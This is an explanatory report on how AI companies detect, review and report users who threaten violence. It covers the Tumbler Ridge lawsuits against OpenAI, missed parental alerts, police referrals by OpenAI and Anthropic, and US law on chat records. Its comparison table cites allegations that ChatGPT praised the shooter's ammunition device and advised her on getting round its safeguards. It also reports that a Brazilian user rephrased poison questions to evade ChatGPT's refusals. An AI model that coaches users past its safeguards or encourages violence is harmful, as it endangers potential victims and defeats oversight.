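Survivors, witnesses, victims' families and the British Columbia government are suing OpenAI in California for negligence over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Victims and relatives also accuse the company of aiding and abetting the shooter, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Witnesses announced 30 of the suits in early September 2026. Premier David Eby said they sued because OpenAI walked away from mediation, according to the Winnipeg Free Press's *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

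Later that month, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of the cases, arguing that courts in British Columbia should hear them. It said that the witnesses and records are there and that the shooting raises questions about the province's policing, schools and mental health treatment (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). That argument is harder to make now that the province is suing in California. On 7 December, OpenAI also argued that it had no legal duty to alert the police, because it does not have a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn".

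Four days earlier, the judge had refused OpenAI's request to keep all of Van Rootselaar's chat logs secret. She ordered their release on 8 December, except for the conversations about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited the continuing police investigation, but the RCMP had not asked for secrecy.

The logs should help outsiders judge what information OpenAI's staff had in June 2025, which is the most important point in dispute. Mother Jones (2026) reported that the victims allege OpenAI "knew the Shooter was planning the attack" and chose not to warn anyone. The magazine also published accounts of the shooter's conversations that autumn, based partly on unnamed sources.

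| Disputed question | OpenAI's position | What plaintiffs or journalists say |
|---|---|---|
| Did staff know in June 2025 that she was planning an attack? | They found no credible or imminent planning | They knew and made a conscious decision not to warn the authorities |
| How did ChatGPT respond to her? | It turned down over 1,800 of her requests and suggested over 500 times that she see a professional | It called an ammunition device she had made "super cute" and advised her on getting round its safeguards |
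| Did updates in autumn 2025 make violent content easier for her to get? | No | Yes |

Both accounts of ChatGPT's replies could be true, because someone who sends many thousands of messages can receive 1,800 refusals and still get help in response to other messages. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting her conversations selectively.

### What OpenAI could have known in June 2025

After a massacre, almost any earlier conversation about guns looks like a clear warning. In June 2025, OpenAI's staff had to distinguish Van Rootselaar from users who write violent fiction, play violent games or have disturbing fantasies they will never act on. The June decision can't be judged by her later conversations, because nobody had seen them yet.

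Two things OpenAI knew at the time count against it. Some of its employees wanted to call the police, so it was possible to read the conversations as dangerous without knowing what would happen later. OpenAI also had recent evidence that a ChatGPT user might commit a mass shooting. In late April 2025, it had found an account it believed belonged to the suspect in a shooting at Florida State University and had given the information to police.

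OpenAI's staff may have been right in June that no attack was imminent, since Van Rootselaar killed nobody for another eight months. But a person can be dangerous for months before an attack becomes imminent. A company that refers only imminent cases will miss such a person unless someone checks again later.

The police also had information that OpenAI presumably lacked, because they had dealt with Van Rootselaar before over her mental health. She had also allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox. A referral would have let officers read the ChatGPT conversations alongside their own records and perhaps ask other companies about her.

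This is a good reason for a company to refer some cases before it is sure, and it applied equally in June 2025. But it doesn't show that a referral would have saved anyone. Police already knew about Van Rootselaar's mental health, and that did not prevent the attack. After a referral in June, officers might have visited her, found no weapon and closed the case.

### Which step failed?

Detection worked. Software found the account, and people read the conversations in plenty of time.

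It is harder to say whether the staff's judgement or OpenAI's threshold was at fault. If the June conversations contained a plan, someone at OpenAI misjudged them. If they contained only violent scenes, managers may have applied the rule correctly, and the rule was too strict. OpenAI has since told the Canadian government that it would report the same account under its looser criteria, which suggests that the rule was the problem. However, OpenAI has an interest in blaming an old rule rather than its managers.

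The clearest failure came after the ban. About a dozen people had debated whether this user might be dangerous enough to report, but OpenAI then lost track of her and found her second account only after police had named her. OpenAI could have foreseen that a user who had alarmed its safety team might soon return.

Banned users can be hard to recognise if they return with a new email address and a different device. OpenAI could still have kept a short list of people it had banned after considering a referral, and compared new accounts with their names, payment details and devices. Any match would have gone to a reviewer who knew the history and could have checked whether the user was still writing about shootings, which is much more worrying after two months than after two days.

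OpenAI's own defence suggests that it had another chance to review Van Rootselaar's activity. The company describes how she reacted to the autumn updates, so she was still using ChatGPT months after the ban. Repeated refusals are evidence about a user. If even a few hundred of the 1,800 refusals came from her second account, software could have counted them and sent the account to a reviewer.

### OpenAI's reason for a high threshold

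OpenAI told Canada's *Globe and Mail* that if it referred users to police too often, officers might show up unannounced and cause a young person "distress". The statement appears in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* (2026), a web page where the US law firm Edelson PC invites victims to contact it. Edelson is already suing OpenAI over other deaths, so it is not a neutral source.

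The concern is serious in this case because, according to the judge, Van Rootselaar had told ChatGPT that she was a minor struggling with her mental health. Many such teenagers never hurt anyone, and a police visit might frighten them and teach them not to confide in anyone.

Edelson asks whether OpenAI's policies accounted for the risk of not reporting, or "only the risk of over-reporting". A company should weigh both risks, and whether it should report a user depends heavily on what share of similar users are dangerous. If one in 500 people who write such conversations will attack someone, and a police visit prevents half of those attacks, police must visit 1,000 people to prevent one attack. If one in 20 will attack someone, police must visit only 40.

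Most people would probably accept 40 upsetting visits to prevent a school shooting, but a thousand would be harder to accept, particularly where some visits could end in violence. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which figure is closer to the real number, and OpenAI may not know either, because it seldom learns what banned users do next.

The critics also have a stronger argument that doesn't depend on these numbers, which is that OpenAI had options between sending armed officers and doing nothing. It could have told the RCMP that the user seemed to be a distressed minor and that it had found no sign of an imminent attack, then let the police decide whether to send a mental health worker. It could also have reopened the case a month later, which would have upset nobody, although staff would first have had to find her second account.

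### A queue that reviewers cannot clear

In the Tumbler Ridge case, reviewers read the conversations in time, but they may reach other warnings too late. *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, an investigation listed by the Pulitzer Center, a US nonprofit that funds journalism, describes a "tiny group" responsible for trawling through millions of ChatGPT messages. Sarah, who used to do this work, felt as though she read people's diaries for a living. The group cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

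OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it sends conversations about harming others to "a small team" that can ban accounts. A small team may be enough, and better software can reduce its work. But OpenAI sets no public time limit for reviewing a possible attack, so outsiders can't check whether the team keeps up.

Even a slight shortage of reviewers creates long delays if it continues. Suppose software flags 1,100 conversations a day and reviewers can close 1,000. After 100 days, 10,000 conversations are waiting. If reviewers read them in the order they were flagged, a new one waits about ten days. If a user writes on Monday about an attack planned for that Friday, a reviewer won't read the conversation until the following week.

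Hiring 10% more reviewers would stop this queue from growing but would not shorten it. To clear it in 50 days, the company would need to close 1,300 conversations a day, 30% more than before. Experienced staff would also have to take time away from the queue to train the new reviewers.

Reading the highest-scoring conversations first would catch explicit threats on the day they arrive. But a conversation in which someone only hints at violence may stay at the bottom of the queue every day, so that nobody ever reads it.

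Companies could also shorten the queue without making anyone safer, by raising the threshold for a flag or automatically closing old cases after a month. More warnings would then be missed. If OpenAI publishes waiting times in its community safety reports, it should also publish how many cases it closed without a person reading them.

### Parental alerts that did not arrive

In October 2026, a US research group reported that OpenAI's alerts to parents of distressed teenagers often failed to arrive.

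The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* compares ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched its teen version on 18 August 2026. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families. Its researchers tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August. After the launch, they checked that their accounts had the new version and ran the same prompts again. They used more than 4,000 prompts in total.

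To test the alerts, researchers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked them to parents' accounts and wrote openly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. In one conversation, a tester posing as a 13-year-old said she had cut herself before and wanted to cut deeper, according to Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. She continued for 15 minutes, and other conversations lasted 30 minutes or an hour, but none of the new accounts produced an alert.

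Testers also sent 450 prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of these called for a crisis resource, such as a helpline number. The parents' accounts received two alerts, one about suicide and self-harm and the other about disordered eating, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). Neither alert was repeated when the sensitive conversations continued.

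Of the 251 prompts, 249 led to no alert, but some of those may not have warranted one. A prompt can call for a helpline number without being serious enough to alert a parent, and OpenAI promises alerts only in "limited high-risk situations". One alert could also cover many prompts from the same teenager. The hour-long conversations on new accounts are better evidence of missed emergencies, because parents would expect an alert about a teenager who talks about suicide for that long.

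OpenAI replied that much of the testing took place before its family controls were fully launched. It also said that linking a teenager's account to a parent's can take several hours while it checks the parent's identity to avoid alerting the wrong adult. It has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour once the accounts are linked. The institute answered that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still had produced no alerts.

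The delay in linking may therefore explain some of the missing alerts, but the researchers concluded that alerts also seemed to depend on an account's history as well as on what the teenager said. Fowler, who writes for the institute, reports four alerts across all its testing, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics.

OpenAI would have a sensible reason to use an account's history, since weeks of dark remarks are stronger evidence than a single remark, and relying on them would cause fewer false alarms. But software that requires a pattern will be slowest to flag people with no such history, such as a teenager who talks about suicide for the first time or someone who has opened a new account after a ban, as Van Rootselaar did.

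The tests don't show whether the software failed to flag the conversations or human reviewers decided against sending alerts. OpenAI would fix the first problem by changing the software's settings and the second by changing the reviewers' instructions. It could find out which happened by checking its own records for the test accounts.

When no alert goes out, a teenager's best chance of getting help may be ChatGPT's advice. On prompts that clinicians thought called for a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its answers before the launch and 23% afterwards. It suggested a specific medical or mental health professional in 68% of answers before and 58% after. After the launch, it more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult, which is useful advice unless the adults at home are causing the problem.

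Many teenagers would not get even these protections. Over a week, testers sent roughly 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults. They mentioned puberty, school lockers and homework, and sometimes said outright that they were 13. OpenAI's age-estimation software moved none of the accounts to the teen version.

The institute takes money from technology companies, including some whose products it tests, but says it has full control over its results. It has also called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until the product is safer, so it is now an advocate as well as a tester. Any parent with two email addresses could easily check its finding about new accounts by linking two accounts, waiting a day and repeating the test.

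### Why companies miss or ignore danger

Reviewing conversations for danger costs money and brings in no revenue. In the earlier example of a loose threshold, a company needed more than 1,000 people reading eight hours a day, which would cost about $146 million a year at $50 an hour. Careful safety review doesn't improve the product in a way customers would notice. OpenAI reportedly pays hundreds of contractors about the same hourly wage to rate ChatGPT's replies, but that work improves a product it sells.

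Changing the model is cheaper than human review because one improvement applies to every conversation. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts that reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65–80%. These changes probably help far more people than human reviewers could reach. But if a user who poses a danger to a school ignores the reply, someone still needs to warn the school, and a company that relies on better replies may put off hiring people who could do so.

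Privacy is a more defensible reason for keeping the team small, since each extra reviewer is another stranger reading users' private conversations. But it doesn't justify a backlog. If OpenAI has decided that a conversation is worrying enough for a person to read, reading it two weeks late intrudes on the user just as much and protects people less.

Growth can also discourage a company from looking for problems. In March 2025, OpenAI and a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a study of heavy ChatGPT users. Safety researchers suggested encouraging people to take breaks during very long sessions, but weren't sure how hard to press the product team, according to the MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. OpenAI didn't act on the idea until months later, after reports of severe harm to some users.

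Growth may not be the whole explanation. Three employees said some colleagues considered the study too small and poorly designed, which would be a fair reason to wait for better evidence. Still, features that send users away face more resistance than features that keep them. The same is true of alerts and police referrals, which may lead users to confide in a competitor's chatbot instead.

The law affects what companies look for. In the same period, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and, because the law required it, child exploitation material. They were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to the Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. This could happen without anyone deciding to ignore suicidal users, because OpenAI had other problems that it was obliged to look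 for or that threatened its business more directly.

Knowing about a danger can also create legal risk for a company. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs rely on the fact that OpenAI's staff read the conversations and argued about them. If nobody had read them, the plaintiffs would find it much harder to show that the company knew about the danger. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer fewer reviews, or fewer written discussions of difficult cases, even though either would make users and the public less safe.

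Choosing not to know about dangerous conversations does not fully protect a company, because its monitoring software also keeps records. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, are suing OpenAI. Edelson, the law firm that filed the suit, says OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages but no meaningful intervention followed. OpenAI says the complaint quoted selective portions of his chats that need more context. If the allegation is true, OpenAI had scores it could have used to recognize the danger but had assigned no one to act on them.

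Finally, few people outside the company are in a position to complain. The students at Tumbler Ridge, for example, could not report the conversation because they did not know it existed.

Outsiders who complain may get no answer. In a test, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent OpenAI 20 reports of harmful content and got no response to 19 of them, according to its *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The group's evidence includes a ChatGPT reply with a five-day diet plan of about 500 calories a day. Twenty reports are a small sample, and a complaint about a bad answer is different from a warning about a dangerous user. But someone worried about a relative's conversations with ChatGPT may have no better way to reach OpenAI than the one the group used.

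## What happens to people whose conversations are reported?

In 2026, AI companies' reports to the police led to a guilty plea in one case, 54 days in custody in another and a felony charge in a third. Police did not arrest two other users, who both said they had been joking. These are the best-documented cases, but OpenAI alone made more than 200 referrals in one quarter.

### A threat against a former girlfriend

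APPSO's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese account based on US news reports, describes a 25-year-old financial analyst at Goldman Sachs in Florida. His girlfriend broke up with him over the phone in March 2026 because she was afraid of how he might react in person. She tried to block him, but he kept calling and texting from temporary numbers.

He also confided in ChatGPT, and over two months his messages became violent. He wrote that he would kill her by the end of the month. He planned to wait outside her gym with flowers and, if she refused to take him back, shoot her and then himself.

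OpenAI's software flagged the chats, human reviewers read them, and the company reported him to the FBI. The FBI passed the records to the county sheriff's office about six days before the arrest. Detectives compared the chats with texts he had sent the woman, decided the threat was credible and arrested him on 29 May.

In August he pleaded guilty to stalking, making a written threat to kill or injure, and using a communications device to commit a felony. He had faced up to 25 years in prison. The judge gave him eight years' probation, the first two with an ankle monitor, without formally entering a felony conviction. He may not contact the woman or possess a gun. According to his lawyer, he had no criminal record and did not actually have a gun.

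Of the five cases, this one best supports referral. The woman already knew he was harassing her, and detectives could use her evidence to check the chats against his behaviour. But she did not know about the plan at the gym, which he had described to ChatGPT.

### Fifty-four days in custody

The evidence against a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo, Brazil, is harder to interpret. BBC News Mundo's *Le dijo a ChatGPT que quería matar a hijo y fue arrestado* (2026) quotes messages he sent to ChatGPT over almost two months. Police believe he was planning to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then kill himself. In one message, he claimed that he had offered someone 50,000 to kill him and the boy, and that the person had refused because the target was a child.

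State police arrested him on 19 June, three days after Brazil's Ministry of Justice sent them the case. They thought he meant to kill his son before 20 June. They found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope on his property.

A senior officer said police had corroborated everything the platform gave them. That claim seems too strong, because officers thought the rope might point to suicide. They were still waiting for forensic tests and searching the man's phone for signs that he had really contacted a hired killer.

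The farmer denies that he intended to hurt his son. He left custody on 13 August because of delays in the investigation, but he must wear an electronic monitor and stay away from the boy and the boy's mother. Prosecutors had not charged him by mid-September. Brazilian law normally treats a crime as committed only once someone starts to carry it out. His lawyer says he never did, and describes the messages as nonsense typed to a chatbot.

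### A diary and two jokes

At 5:10 on a Saturday morning in September, a 30-year-old woman in Florida told Claude that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) gives these times. Anthropic's software passed the messages to human reviewers, who reported them, and deputies arrested her at home without incident. She later said she used AI like a "diary", according to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026).

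By 30 September she faced a felony charge under a Florida law on written or electronic threats of mass shootings and terrorism. The court scheduled her arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant answers the charge, for 2 November. Her explanation suggests that she did not expect anyone to read the messages, whereas people usually make threats to frighten someone. It does not prove that she was harmless, because people do write real plans in diaries. A conviction would show that her words broke the law, subject to constitutional limits on punishing speech, but not that she would have attacked anyone.

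Anthropic also reported the San Francisco man who claimed to have its chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". It closed his account and called the report an example of its safeguards "working as intended", according to Brinsa.

On 24 November, a man in his 40s in South Korea, angry with Claude's answers, wrote that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and send explosives by freight. *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* (Kim, 2026) reports that Anthropic immediately gave the FBI his messages and user information. The FBI alerted South Korean police, who went to his home on 2 December with a special unit on standby. They found no explosives. He told them he had been swearing at the chatbot as a joke, and they closed the matter at the scene.

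New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) called the police's arrival at the man's home a raid, while Moon (2026), in *Korean police visit man's home after bomb threats made on Claude*, called it a visit. The authorities were still considering whether he could be criminally liable for the messages, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026).

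| User | How fast things moved | What the company passed on | What police learned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida analyst | Arrest about six days after the FBI told the sheriff | Chat records | His texts to the woman fitted the chats | Guilty plea, eight years' probation |
| Brazilian farmer | Arrest three days after state police got the case | His messages | He had a knotted rope and four bottles of unidentified substances | 54 days in custody, no charge by mid-September |
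| Florida woman | Felony charge four days after her first message | Her statements about the shooting and the gun | She said she used AI like a diary | Felony case |
| San Francisco man | Report to police four days after his message | Identifying details, but not the messages | Nothing that led to an arrest | Account closed, no charge by 4 September |
| South Korean man | Police visit eight days after his message | Messages and user information | He had no explosives | Closed at the scene |

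Anthropic waited from Friday afternoon until nine on Tuesday morning to tell San Francisco police that the man with the rifle intended to kill its employees. That was slow if the company believed him. In the South Korean case, Anthropic reportedly acted at once, and most of the eight days passed while the FBI contacted Seoul and police traced the man through his IP address. If he had really had explosives, he could have mailed them in that time.

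### Half a conversation as evidence

The Brazilian farmer's lawyers complain that the police received only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Leaving out a reply can change what a message appears to mean. For example, "Yes, on Friday, with the knife" is harmless if ChatGPT has just asked a user when the villain of his novel will strike, but close to a confession if it has asked whether he is thinking of hurting his wife.

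The chatbot's replies can also show whether it encouraged the user. An offhand remark may grow into a detailed plan because the chatbot keeps asking for the next step. A real plan would still be dangerous, but the chatbot's encouragement could affect how a court judges the user's intent.

The full conversation could equally help the prosecution. Investigators allege that the farmer researched poisons, including ricin, and rephrased his questions to get around ChatGPT's safeguards. ChatGPT's refusals would be the best evidence that he rephrased them for that reason, because he would have had nothing to get around if it had answered his first question freely.

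A company may have good reason to send police as little as possible, since every extra page reveals more of someone's private life. But leaving out the chatbot's replies does little for the user's privacy when police already have the user's messages. It may protect the company more, because a reply that encouraged violence would embarrass the company and could help someone sue it. OpenAI has not publicly explained what it sent to the FBI in this case, and the replies may have been left out somewhere between the FBI and the state police.

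*Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) reports that experts question the limits of chat messages as evidence and stress that whole conversations need to be analysed. Courts will face this problem more often. The *Washington Post* found at least 12 US criminal or civil cases from the past two years that used chatbot conversations as evidence, according to Global Times' *韩国男子与Claude聊天扬言炸Anthropic公司，惊动FBI* (2026). The same article describes a South Korean serial murder case in which the suspect had asked ChatGPT about the lethal risk of mixing drugs with alcohol. Police treated the question as an important clue that the killings were deliberate. A worried parent might ask the same question, so its value as evidence depends mostly on what else police know.

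Anthropic gave police even less in San Francisco. It reported the man with the rifle but refused to show officers his messages, citing internal policy, according to Boguslaw, a reporter for *The American Prospect*. The officers had a name and an accusation but could not check whether the conversation read like a joke. Although a company could reasonably ask police to get a warrant before it hands over a chat, naming the user without sharing the chat takes away their anonymity and withholds context that might protect them.

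### When the company reports threats against itself

San Francisco police records show that Anthropic reported threats against its staff at least nine times in 2026. Five came from conversations with Claude or its customer support service. In all five cases, Anthropic gave police identifying details such as names, email addresses, phone numbers and billing addresses. It did so even when its security staff doubted the threat, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), which relays reporting by the *San Francisco Standard*.

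On 29 July, a user told Claude to call 911 and say that he was taking 20 pounds of C4, a plastic explosive, to Anthropic's office that afternoon. Claude answered with a suicide helpline and the emergency number. Anthropic went to the police the next day. Its analyst told them that he didn't find the threat credible, because no attack had occurred, and that the offices were closed that week.

A report made after the deadline can't prevent the attack, but it can help if the person tries again. The report also put a user's phone number and billing address in a police file over a threat the analyst did not believe.

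In June, Anthropic reported an Oklahoma man to police after he wrote in a support chat that he would come to the office with his pistol. He had failed to get a refund or reach a human support agent. A security employee ran a background check, found a criminal history involving violence and told police he considered the threat credible, though Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma. The man later said the company "did what it was supposed to do".

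He also said Anthropic had let him keep his account. The man who claimed to have a rifle lost his account, although the employee who reported him did not fear for his own safety and mainly wanted the incident documented. At least in these two cases, the penalties did not match the staff's own estimates of danger.

AI companies have good reason to take threats seriously. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reported that in April 2026, a man allegedly travelled from Texas to San Francisco to kill OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and threw a firebomb at his home. Less than an hour later, he allegedly threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. A few days after the San Francisco man's messages about Amodei, guards in Anthropic's lobby stopped someone who said that an executive would be killed, according to Brinsa.

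Any employer that received a bomb threat by letter would probably call the police, and some of the Claude users were in effect writing to Anthropic. The Oklahoma man was addressing its support service, and the user who mentioned C4 asked for his message to be passed on. Both have a weaker claim to privacy than the woman who thought she was keeping a diary.

Anthropic is the alleged victim, yet it also holds the evidence and decides what police may see. The Florida case shows that it reports some threats against other people, but it publishes no threshold for referrals, so outsiders can't check whether it judges those threats by the same standard as threats against itself.

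Anthropic could reduce this conflict by giving each such case to a reviewer outside its security department and replacing the target's name with "a person known to the user". If the reviewer decided against reporting the threat, the company would need a specific reason to report it anyway, such as evidence that the user had visited the office. It could still warn its guards and keep its own record. According to Boguslaw, Anthropic told the *Wall Street Journal* that it already tracks worrying behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process".

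Boguslaw sees this as part of a wider effort to watch the company's opponents. An Anthropic job advertisement listed "activism" among the threats an intelligence specialist would investigate, alongside terrorism and crime. In a podcast interview, an Anthropic security manager described using an outside service to learn that a protest near an executive's meeting would start early. Keeping an executive away from a crowd is ordinary security work, and nothing in the article shows that staff searched protesters' chats. But a department that lists activism as a threat should not also decide which angry users to report.

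### Sending police to someone in crisis

When OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might refer users to the police, many people objected that armed officers often make a mental health crisis worse. Al-Sibai, in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, collected their reactions and mentioned a man whom police had killed earlier that year after he fell into a psychosis linked to AI. She did not suggest that an AI company had called the officers. The man's death shows how dangerous such encounters can be, but it doesn't show how often referrals lead to them.

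None of the five police responses is known to have injured anyone. Someone could easily have been hurt in the Brazilian case, because the farmer had told ChatGPT he was thinking of buying a gun and shooting at police so they would kill him. If officers had arrived with only his name and a warning about his son, the confrontation he described might have happened. A company that refers someone like this should tell police about the suicidal messages as well as the threats, so they can bring a negotiator or a mental health worker.

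Even a calm visit does some harm. The South Korean man had officers in his home and a special unit waiting nearby because of an angry message to a chatbot. The Florida analyst lost his job in June, two months before he pleaded guilty, and an innocent person could lose a job in the same way.

### Mistaken identity and planted threats

A company knows which account sent a message but may not know who typed it. Couples share accounts, and teenagers borrow their parents' laptops. An IP address normally identifies an internet connection, which a whole household may use. South Korean police went to the right person, judging by his own explanation, but if he had shared the connection with a brother, they would have needed more than the address to tell which of them had sent the message.

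Someone could also plant a threat to frame another person. In swatting, a person makes a false report so that armed police raid somebody else's home. Al-Sibai asked OpenAI how it would protect people from a swatter who pretended to be them and typed violent threats into ChatGPT, but OpenAI had not answered when she published. The swatter might open an account in an ex-partner's name or use a stolen password. Anthropic has seen attackers use stolen credentials for other kinds of misuse.

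As of December 2026, no confirmed case of either mistake after an AI company's referral appears to be public. Outsiders would have trouble finding one, since police have little reason to announce that they visited the wrong house.

Companies can make planted threats harder to pass off as genuine. Two months of messages about a real breakup would take great effort to fake, but anyone can create a new account and type one explicit threat. Before naming anybody, an investigator could check whether the payment details, device and usual location fit the supposed user, and then tell the police about any mismatch. These checks take time, however, and a threat to act that same afternoon leaves little time for them.

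### Users who stop confiding

After the Florida woman's arrest, the sheriff warned the public that "you are never truly anonymous" when using AI. The warning may discourage some people from typing threats, but it may also discourage others from telling a chatbot about violent thoughts that frighten them. APPSO argues that users who fear monitoring may hide the feelings they most need help with. Reviewers would then also see fewer warning signs.

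Therapists have long faced a similar problem. In 1969, a patient in California told his therapist that he planned to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist informed the police but not Tarasoff, and the patient killed her. In 1976, the state's Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens, even if this breaks confidentiality.

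People still go to therapists, so a known exception to confidentiality need not destroy trust. But a therapist can ask patients what they meant and often knows them well, whereas a reviewer at an AI company usually has only the text. Patients also generally know that their therapist is listening, while the Florida woman seems not to have realised that anyone at Anthropic might read her chats.

Professionals may also become more cautious. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender quoted by Al-Sibai, worried that referrals could threaten confidentiality for criminal defence lawyers, who often write about crimes. A lawyer who pastes a client's account of a stabbing into a chatbot might trigger a review, although a competent reviewer should recognise a legal document.

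These arguments are plausible, but none of these sources measures how many users have stopped confiding. OpenAI has published the share of users who express suicidal thoughts in a week, so it could check in its own data whether disclosures of suicidal or violent thoughts fell in Florida after the arrests there but not in other states. A fall would not prove that people felt better, because they might have gone to another chatbot or told no one.

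### Did the referrals prevent violence?

The best reply to these objections is that some of the people reported may have been about to kill someone. If the analyst wrote his deadline in May, detectives arrested him two days before it passed. Blocking him had not stopped his calls to the woman, and the court has now forbidden him to contact her. The referral therefore helped her even if he would never have carried out the plan.

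In Brazil, the farmer's arrest may have saved a child's life. Police arrested him the day before the date by which they believed he would act. If they were right, 54 days in custody was a small harm by comparison, but if he was only talking nonsense, he lost his freedom and contact with his son for almost two months over messages to software. The forensic results and his phone may help show which is true.

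Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, compares the Florida woman's case with Tumbler Ridge and says Anthropic seems at least to be trying to avoid a similar failure. Avoiding such a failure is a good reason to investigate a threat against a sheriff's office, but a weaker reason to report threats that the company's own staff don't believe, since each doubtful report takes time that officers could spend on a case like the analyst's.

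### Why arrests in the news cannot give an error rate

Arrests are much more likely to reach the news than police visits that don't lead to one. Suppose a company refers 200 people to the police, who arrest ten of them. If journalists cover eight of the arrests and two of the other 190 cases, readers will see arrests in eight of ten cases. They might conclude that 80% of referrals are justified, even though only 5% led to an arrest.

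The bias can also run in the opposite direction. A police visit over a joke is newsworthy, and the San Francisco cases became public because a newspaper obtained police records. A reader who saw only these cases might think that companies mostly report harmless people.

An arrest is also a poor measure of whether the company was right. Police held the farmer for weeks without establishing that he had taken any step towards a killing. A person can be guilty of making a threat without having meant to carry it out. Police may also find no weapon at the home of someone who buys one a month later. If no attack follows a police visit, that is either because the visit prevented one or because none would have happened anyway.

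Researchers would need the outcomes of all referrals, or of a random sample, to estimate an error rate, including cases that police closed after a brief visit. They could also compare users who narrowly met the company's criteria with users who narrowly missed them, and ask police how many in each group later hurt someone. Attacks are so rare that even several hundred cases might not give a clear answer. The comparison could still show how often police found weapons, stalking or other preparations, and outsiders would learn far more from that than from a handful of arrests.

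## What does the law require, allow and forbid?

US law requires an AI company to report child sexual abuse material it finds on its service. No federal statute requires the company to report a user who seems to be planning a murder, though the law usually allows such a report. Most of the rules on handing chats to the government come from the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986 with email and rented computer storage in mind.

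### What police can demand

The Act requires stronger legal demands for more sensitive data. The table applies these rules, found in section 2703 of the U.S. Code, to a chatbot user's account.

| Demand | What the government must show | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Usually only that the data are relevant, and no judge has to approve it first | Name, address, payment details, login times and IP addresses |
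| Court order | "Specific and articulable facts" suggesting that the data matter to a criminal investigation | Other records about the account, but not what anyone typed |
| Warrant | Probable cause to expect evidence of a crime | The prompts and the replies |

A detective with a subpoena could learn that someone had used ChatGPT from a particular house at 3 a.m. on the day of a fire, but would need a warrant to read what they asked.

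The statute itself protects content less than the table suggests. It still lets the government get messages more than 180 days old with a subpoena or court order if the government notifies the user, and that notice can be delayed. In 2010, a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Constitution requires a warrant for the content of emails (Suarez and Mieczkowski, *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, 2026). That ruling binds federal courts in only four states, but large technology companies apply it nationwide.

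Google and OpenAI both require a warrant for content. In its policy, xAI asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", which *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) describes as more ambiguous.

Police who fear that a user will delete a chat can tell the company to preserve it while they apply for a warrant. The company must then keep a copy for 90 days, and for another 90 if the police ask again. No judge has to approve the request, but the police can't read the copy until they have the warrant.

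### Does the Act cover chatbots?

The Act applies to services that let people send and receive messages, and to services that store or process data for the public. According to Lawfare, Congress defined both broadly, hoping to future-proof the law. A chatbot resembles both, but the user's message goes to a computer instead of another person, and the company may use the text for its own purposes.

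Pfefferkorn thinks the Act clearly covers chatbots. She points out that courts have accepted for more than 20 years that a browser and a website exchange "electronic communications", even though no human is at the other end. She also cites the surveillance experts Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, who conclude from the Act's legislative history that a message can have "contents" without a second person to receive it.

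*From Prompt to Production*, an article from the Colorado Bar Association, compares chatbots with social networks. In *Crispin v. Christian Audigier*, a court held that the Stored Communications Act covered private messages on Facebook and MySpace, so the companies could not hand them over in response to civil subpoenas. If courts treat chats the same way, someone suing a ChatGPT user could not get the chats from OpenAI with a subpoena, though the user might still have to produce them.

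The best argument against coverage is that the Act protects data a company stores or processes for a customer only if the company may not read the data for any other purpose. OpenAI trains on consumers' chats unless they opt out, so users who haven't opted out could lose the Act's protection, even if they never noticed the setting. A California appeals court used similar reasoning against Snap and Meta in 2024, and the state's Supreme Court agreed to review the ruling.

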